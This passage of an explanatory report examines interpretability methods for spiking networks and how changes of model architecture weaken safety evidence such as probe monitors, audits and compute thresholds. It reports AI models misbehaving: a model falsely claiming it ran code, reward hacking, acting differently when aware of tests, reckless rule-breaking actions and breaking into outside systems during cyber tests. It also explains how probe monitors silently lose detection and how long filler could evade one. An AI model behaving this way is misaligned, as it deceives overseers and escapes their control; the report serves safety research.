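The study also provides little evidence about whether the order of spikes carries information. It counts two spikes as related only if they occur in the same step, and it measures a neuron's information about the image from its spike count. The network runs for four steps per image, and the average neuron fires about once in every 14 images, so very few neurons fire more than once for the same image.

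### What SAEs and steering would need

Nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder for a spiking network of this kind. The main difficulty would be choosing the vector to decompose. An SAE trained on spike counts would miss timing, just as a probe on counts does. One trained on whole spike trains would capture timing but treat a shifted pattern as a new one. In a window of 20 steps, "A, then B two steps later" can start at 18 different steps, so the SAE might need 18 features for one concept. A dictionary whose features can slide along the time axis would need only one.

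Membrane potentials are another candidate for analysis. They are ordinary numbers that exist at every time step and summarise a neuron's recent input. But a neuron's potential resets when it fires, so a low value may mean that the neuron received no input or that it has just fired. A researcher would therefore want to analyse the potentials and the spikes together.

The natural equivalent of steering by adding a vector to the residual stream is adding a constant current to some neurons. Take the leaky neuron from the report's first section, which receives 0.5 at every step and first fires at step 3. With an extra 0.1 at every step, it first fires at step 2. It still fires exactly once in the first three steps, so comparing spike counts over that window would miss the change, but a network that depends on spike order might behave differently. Patching is complicated too, because removing one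 spike changes the neuron's reset and so can shift all its later spikes.

### Reading a neuromorphic chip

All of these methods require access to the spikes, and most were developed in simulations that expose every variable. On a neuromorphic chip, access depends on the hardware. Intel's Loihi 2, a digital research chip, keeps each neuron's state in memory next to the circuits that update it and advances in synchronised time steps. Its potentials and weights are therefore stored numbers that software can read between steps. In a partly analogue system such as Neurogrid, researchers have to measure voltages instead.

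Reading every neuron's potential at every step would defeat the purpose of an energy-saving chip. In a network of a million neurons running at 1,000 steps per second, copying every potential at two bytes each would produce 2 gigabytes per second. If 2% of the neurons fire at each step, listing their three-byte addresses produces only 60 megabytes per second. SAM needs only the spikes. TSA also needs the weights and the output potentials, and most forms of patching require changing states as well as reading them.

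A less demanding option is to record only the input and the starting state, then replay the run in a simulator that exposes everything. This works if the run is exactly repeatable. A digital chip with synchronised steps should give the same spikes each time, if the replay uses the same random seeds for any artificial noise in the neurons. Analogue circuits vary slightly from run to run. Live input also varies, because an event camera pointed twice at the same scene won't send identical spikes.

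Noise between runs affects patching most, because patching compares two runs that are supposed to differ in one place. If noise alone moves the output with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.28. A researcher would then need about 32 pairs of runs for a true effect of 0.1 to be two standard errors above zero, compared with one pair on an exactly repeatable chip.

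Loihi chips can also change their own weights while running, which is another obstacle to repeating results. Learning rules such as e-prop and DECOLLE suit chips because they avoid sending errors back through the whole network, and DECOLLE lets a network keep adapting in use. A probe fitted on Monday may then be applied to a slightly different network on Friday. Researchers can save the weights along with the spikes and switch learning off during a test, but the results then apply to the saved network, while the one in use keeps changing.

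## What a change of architecture does to safety evidence

When a chip changes its own weights, developers have to decide how much of the old safety evidence still applies, as they do on a larger scale whenever they replace a model. The answer depends on what the evidence consists of. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published system cards (reports on a model's testing) and risk reports throughout 2026 that show how one large developer uses interpretability.

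### What Anthropic checks inside its models

Anthropic used SAE features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card, an automated pipeline sampled transcripts and tracked features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task). Researchers also looked at features during particular incidents. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, describes one in which features labelled "rootkit/backdoor" and "software vulnerabilities" were active as an early version of the model used a trick that it called "sneaky".

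Anthropic also checked Mythos Preview for test awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. In about 6.5% of audit turns, the model internally treated the situation as a safety evaluation without saying so. Anthropic therefore suppressed the model's internal representations of test awareness and studied whether its behaviour changed, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. If, for example, a model took a forbidden shortcut in 1% of runs normally and in 6% with test awareness suppressed, the 1% figure would be too optimistic for real use. The researchers would also need to suppress a random direction of the same size as a control, because any disturbance might make a model behave worse.

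In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic used interpretability to examine the model's activations, which indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules at the time.

By September, Anthropic was using natural language autoencoders, which turn the activation at one token into a written description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how a Claude-based investigator used this tool on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. In one coding session, the model reported that its second strategy for a browser game had won decisively "in my runs", though it had no tools to run code. The descriptions of its activations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

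Anthropic found such problems consistent with those in earlier models and did not consider them signs of significant misalignment. All the activations in this analysis came from an early snapshot of the model, while most other tests in the card used the final one. Even applying the result to the released model therefore assumes that it still holds after some further training.

### What the documents disclose about architecture

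The Mythos 5.1 card describes the training data, the later training that makes the model an assistant, and the knowledge cutoff, but it doesn't specify whether the model is dense or a mixture of experts, or whether it uses recurrent layers. The card for its successor, Mythos 5.2, seems no more informative, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between its training section and earlier ones. So outsiders can't tell from these cards whether Anthropic changed the architecture between the two models.

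Anthropic does repeat its checks. It says it analyzed Mythos 5.1 with the same kind of pipeline as Claude Opus 5, and it has since published comparable figures for four models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), collects these figures. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

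Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much test awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The comparison also assumes that the tools work equally well on every model. If the tools got better at detecting test awareness, the share would rise even if the models hadn't changed. A change of architecture would make that explanation harder to rule out.

Interpretability plays only a supporting role in Anthropic's overall judgement of risk. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview relies mainly on behavioural tests, monitoring, security controls and experience with earlier models, and describes a "limited amount" of interpretability work as further reassurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also draws on experience with earlier models, arguing that because none of them showed signs of pursuing dangerous goals in use, the development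 process probably doesn't tend to produce models that do.

Anthropic limits this argument to "models with traits broadly similar to these past models". It gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was unusually large. Anthropic doesn't say whether a new architecture would reduce that weight further. It redacted some of the discussion to protect intellectual property, so the public version may leave out a comparison of the designs.

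### Artefacts, procedures and findings

Some of this evidence comes from tools that researchers fitted to one set of weights, including probes, SAEs, steering vectors and natural language autoencoders. For example, the "rootkit/backdoor" feature is number 432,839 in its dictionary, and that number would almost certainly refer to something else in an SAE trained on another model. Measurements such as the 6.5% also describe only the model version the researchers tested.

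A procedure is more durable because researchers can run it again. They can compute a new steering vector from the same contrasting prompts, or give an investigator new transcripts and a newly trained tool. But the procedure has some built-in assumptions, such as that the same layer and token position will work again.

General findings are claims about models as a class, such as "language models represent test awareness as a direction." Another example is that small changes to Anthropic's normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment when Anthropic tried to train misaligned models on purpose. Anthropic says that those experiments used the much less capable Claude Sonnet 4 models, which significantly limits its confidence that the result holds for Mythos Preview.

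Most safety conclusions need a tool, a procedure and a general assumption. The reassuring result for Mythos 5.1, for example, used a tool fitted to the model's activations, a procedure for reviewing transcripts, and the assumption that the tool's descriptions reflect what a model represents. After a change of architecture, developers would have to rebuild the tool and would probably rerun the procedure, but nothing would force them to test the assumption again.

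### When a probe's threshold no longer fits

A probe used as a monitor shows how evidence can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose that its scores on harmless conversations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores on harmful ones have a mean of 4 and the same spread. The developer wants false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations and therefore sets the threshold at 2.33. The monitor then catches

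P(score > 2.33) = Φ(4 − 2.33) = 95%

of the harmful conversations, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

The developer now replaces the model and keeps the probe. If both means rise by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 above the harmless mean, and the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 3.4%. On a million harmless conversations a day, that is 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. If both means fall by 0.5, the false alarm rate drops to about 0.2%, but the monitor misses about 12% of harmful conversations instead of about 5%.

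| Change in the scores | False alarms, old threshold | Harmful cases caught, old threshold | Harmful cases caught after resetting false alarms to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% | 95% |
| Both means rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 99% | 95% |
| Both means fall by 0.5 | 0.2% | 88% | 95% |
| Harmful mean falls from 4 to 2 | 1% | 37% | 37% |

Recalibration fully repairs a shift that affects both groups equally, because moving the threshold by 0.5 restores its original position relative to both groups. It's also easy, because it requires only harmless conversations, which are plentiful. The developer sets the threshold at the score that 99% of them stay below.

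The last row is the dangerous case. The scores for harmless conversations haven't changed, so the false-alarm rate is still exactly 1% and the monitor seems to work normally in daily use. But it now misses almost two thirds of the harmful conversations. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% of them again would cause false alarms on 36% of harmless ones. A new threshold can't restore information the score has lost, so the developer would have to retrain the probe, move it to another layer, or accept that a linear probe can't detect the property in the new model.

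Only harmful examples can reveal this problem, and real ones may be rare. If the true detection rate is 95%, an estimate from 100 examples has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a test of that size would clearly show a fall to 37% but not one to 93%. Researchers often have to stage examples of deception, and a new model may represent staged and real deception differently even if the old one didn't.

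### Four changes of architecture

The amount of work needed after a change depends on which part of the model is new:

| Change | Old probes, SAEs and steering vectors | Procedures | Findings most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, same design | Retrain | Rerun | Those that depend on capability |
| Dense to MoE | Retrain, then test by route | Rerun on the residual stream and record the experts | Which components matter, and how circuits form |
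| Attention to recurrent state | Retrain, then test by prompt length | Rerun on the residual stream and develop tools for the state | Where the model stores and moves information |
| Ordinary to spiking, integer code | Try on the decoded values, retrain if needed | Rerun after decoding | Few, if only the coding changed |
| Ordinary to spiking, timing code | Discard | Rebuild around spike times | Nearly all |

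Even a new model of the same design usually needs new probes, because it may store similar features in unrelated directions. Old probes are more likely to work if the developer made the new model by training the old one further, as with Anthropic's snapshots, but their thresholds may still shift.

In an MoE model, the average score can hide differences between routes. Suppose half of all conversations go through experts that raise the probe's score by 0.5, and half through experts that lower it by 0.5. The overall means are still 0 and 4. If the developer resets a single threshold to give 1% false alarms overall, the monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations, but only 82% of those on the lower-scoring route. Separate thresholds for the two routes would restore 95% for both. The suppression test for test awareness also needs a control run with the experts held fixed, because a steering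 vector can change which experts run. If misbehaviour rises only when the experts are free to change, the researchers may have disrupted the model instead of revealing how it behaves when it isn't aware of a test.

A recurrent model can lose information over a long prompt, even if linear probes work well on its residual stream, so a monitor's detection rate may depend on how far back the evidence is. Suppose the probe's mean score on harmful prompts is 4 when they are short and 2 when they are long. If 5% of the test prompts are long, the overall detection rate would be 92%, which looks acceptable, but the monitor would miss most of the long harmful prompts. An attacker could exploit this by putting the harmful request early and following it with pages of filler.

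In a spiking network, a probe's accuracy depends on how the spikes encode the property it detects. If SpikingBrain's rounding adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.06 to each probe score, the scores' standard deviation grows only from 1 to 1.002, and the rates of false alarms and missed detections barely change. But if a network encodes the property only in the order of its spikes, a probe on spike counts does no better than chance, so at a 1% false-alarm rate it would detect 1% of harmful inputs.

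### Does a new architecture void the old evidence?

There is a serious argument that a change of architecture weakens safety evidence. Tools fitted to the old model stop working, and most general findings come from dense transformers, so they may not describe the new model. Experience with earlier models is also weaker evidence about a model that is built differently, just as it was weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than its predecessor.

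*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes a broader version of this argument. It draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that current oversight relies on properties that AI systems happen to have and may lose. For example, today's systems mostly store memories and communicate with one another in text, but future ones might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. The experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason internally, without writing out their steps, will become dominant.

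The reply is that developers rebuild most of the evidence for every model anyway. Anthropic, for example, reruns its audits, behavioural tests and interpretability pipeline for each model rather than relying on a probe trained on Opus 5 to justify releasing Mythos 5.2. Behavioural tests need only inputs and outputs, so they work on any architecture. On this view, a new architecture means some additional engineering and one more round of testing.

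The reply is right about the tools and the measurements, but it overlooks what a rerun takes for granted. If an audit of a new architecture finds nothing, either the model has no problem or the audit can't see it. How reassuring the result is depends on how often the method finds problems that are really there. Suppose there's a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden flaw, and that the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If it detects the flaw 90% of the time, the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is

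0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 1.2%

If the audit detects the flaw only 30% of the time on the new architecture, the same clean result leaves a 7.6% chance that the flaw is present, and the audit's output would not show that the detection rate was lower.

Audits can miss serious problems even without a known change of architecture. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a misconfigured environment and no legitimate solution. These tests help with a failure Anthropic now knows about, but some failures specific to a new architecture will be unfamiliar.

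A developer that changes architecture should revalidate its methods before it uses them to judge the model. It could plant the same flaws in small models with the old and new architectures and compare how often each method finds them. If detection falls from 90% to 30%, the developer should repair the method or give its results less weight. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but that bias affects both architectures. Paulo and colleagues did something similar when they trained Mamba to give wrong answers whenever a prompt mentioned Bob, then checked whether probes could still find the right answers.

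Running the old and new models on the same conversations would also help. Where their probes disagree, people can read the transcripts and find out which probe is wrong. When the probes agree on 99% of transcripts, this is much more efficient than reading transcripts at random.

How much this matters depends on how heavily developers rely on interpretability. At present, a failure of Anthropic's internal analyses would weaken its safety case without destroying it. Taylor and colleagues consider such methods a promising backstop that isn't yet mature enough to replace other kinds of oversight, though linear probes are starting to enter production. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicates that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight, so developers may soon rely more on interpretability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track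 and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on, and design systems to preserve access for oversight. Developers could do part of this by stating in a system card whether the architecture changed and which methods they revalidated.

### Can regulators audit neuromorphic systems?

In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that neuromorphic systems escape current AI rules almost entirely. They say that regulatory thresholds based on computation don't apply to chips that work with spikes, that audits of weights become obsolete when the weights keep changing, and that records of training data lose their meaning when a system learns from its surroundings.

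Kashif and colleagues' main evidence on compute thresholds is a benchmark of IBM's NorthPole chip. A server with 16 NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter language model with 2.5 times less delay than an Nvidia H100 and produced 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy. They conclude that rules based on floating-point operations can't capture such gains.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order from 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Both thresholds apply to training, while the NorthPole benchmark measures how efficiently a chip runs a finished model. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a 3-billion-parameter model would need about 560 trillion tokens of training to reach the EU threshold, whether it later ran on NorthPole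 or an H100.

The benchmark used an ordinary transformer, not a spiking network, with weights and activations rounded to four bits, so anyone can count its operations, roughly 6 billion per token. Part of the energy gap comes from the batch sizes, because the H100 processed one sequence at a time to minimise delay, while NorthPole processed 28 at once.

Developers could exploit a weakness in compute thresholds by converting a model to a different architecture. Suppose a developer trains a transformer with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and converts it to a spiking model with another 10²³. The new model is at a hundredth of the EU threshold if a regulator counts only the conversion, but above the threshold if the regulator includes the original training. A network trained from scratch on a neuromorphic chip would be harder to classify, because it mostly adds up spikes instead of multiplying floating-point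 numbers, and someone would have to decide how many spikes equal one operation.

Kashif and colleagues also claim that neuromorphic systems resist every kind of audit, including white-box audits, which inspect weights and activations. They are right that a system whose weights change in use is hard to certify, since the audited network may no longer exist a week later. But this difficulty comes from continual learning, not from spikes. SpikingBrain's weights stay fixed when it runs, and an auditor could examine them like any others. A conventional model that kept updating its weights between sessions, one of the changes Taylor and colleagues warn about, would have the same problem as a learning chip.

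Access to a chip's internals is an obstacle on some hardware, especially partly analogue chips, but digital chips can expose their states and switch learning off for a test. Black-box tests need no such access. Kashif and colleagues also predict that a heatmap of what a spiking network attended to would be unintelligible, but in 2021 Kim and Panda had already produced readable heatmaps from spike intervals, although only for small photographs in a simulated network.

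One proposed replacement is for manufacturers to publish how much energy a chip uses per output. This would be useful to buyers but of little use for judging risk. In the NorthPole benchmark, the same model used about 0.024 joules per token on one chip and 1.7 on the other, but it could cause the same harm on both.

The other proposal is more relevant to safety evidence. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag whenever they change a connection, so a log could record the ratio

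changed weights / all weights

over each period. If a chip with a million connections changes 1,000 of them, the ratio is 0.001. A sudden rise would show that the system is adapting or that someone has tampered with it, without revealing the weights. Kashif and colleagues suggest restricting any system that exceeds a set limit.

The ratio measures how many weights changed, but not which ones or by how much. Tiny adjustments to every connection would give a ratio of 1 and might have no effect, while a large change to the ten connections that matter most for a refusal would give a ratio of 0.00001 and might disable the refusal. The log is therefore more useful for deciding when to retest than for measuring safety.

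Testing the probe on a fixed set of reference inputs would detect such changes more directly. With the probe from the earlier example, the average score on 1,000 harmless inputs has a standard error of 0.03, so a shift of 0.5 would be unmistakable. The average score on 100 harmful inputs would be accurate to 0.1, enough to show a fall in that average from 4 to 2. The chip would have to stop learning during the check, or it might learn to recognise the reference inputs.
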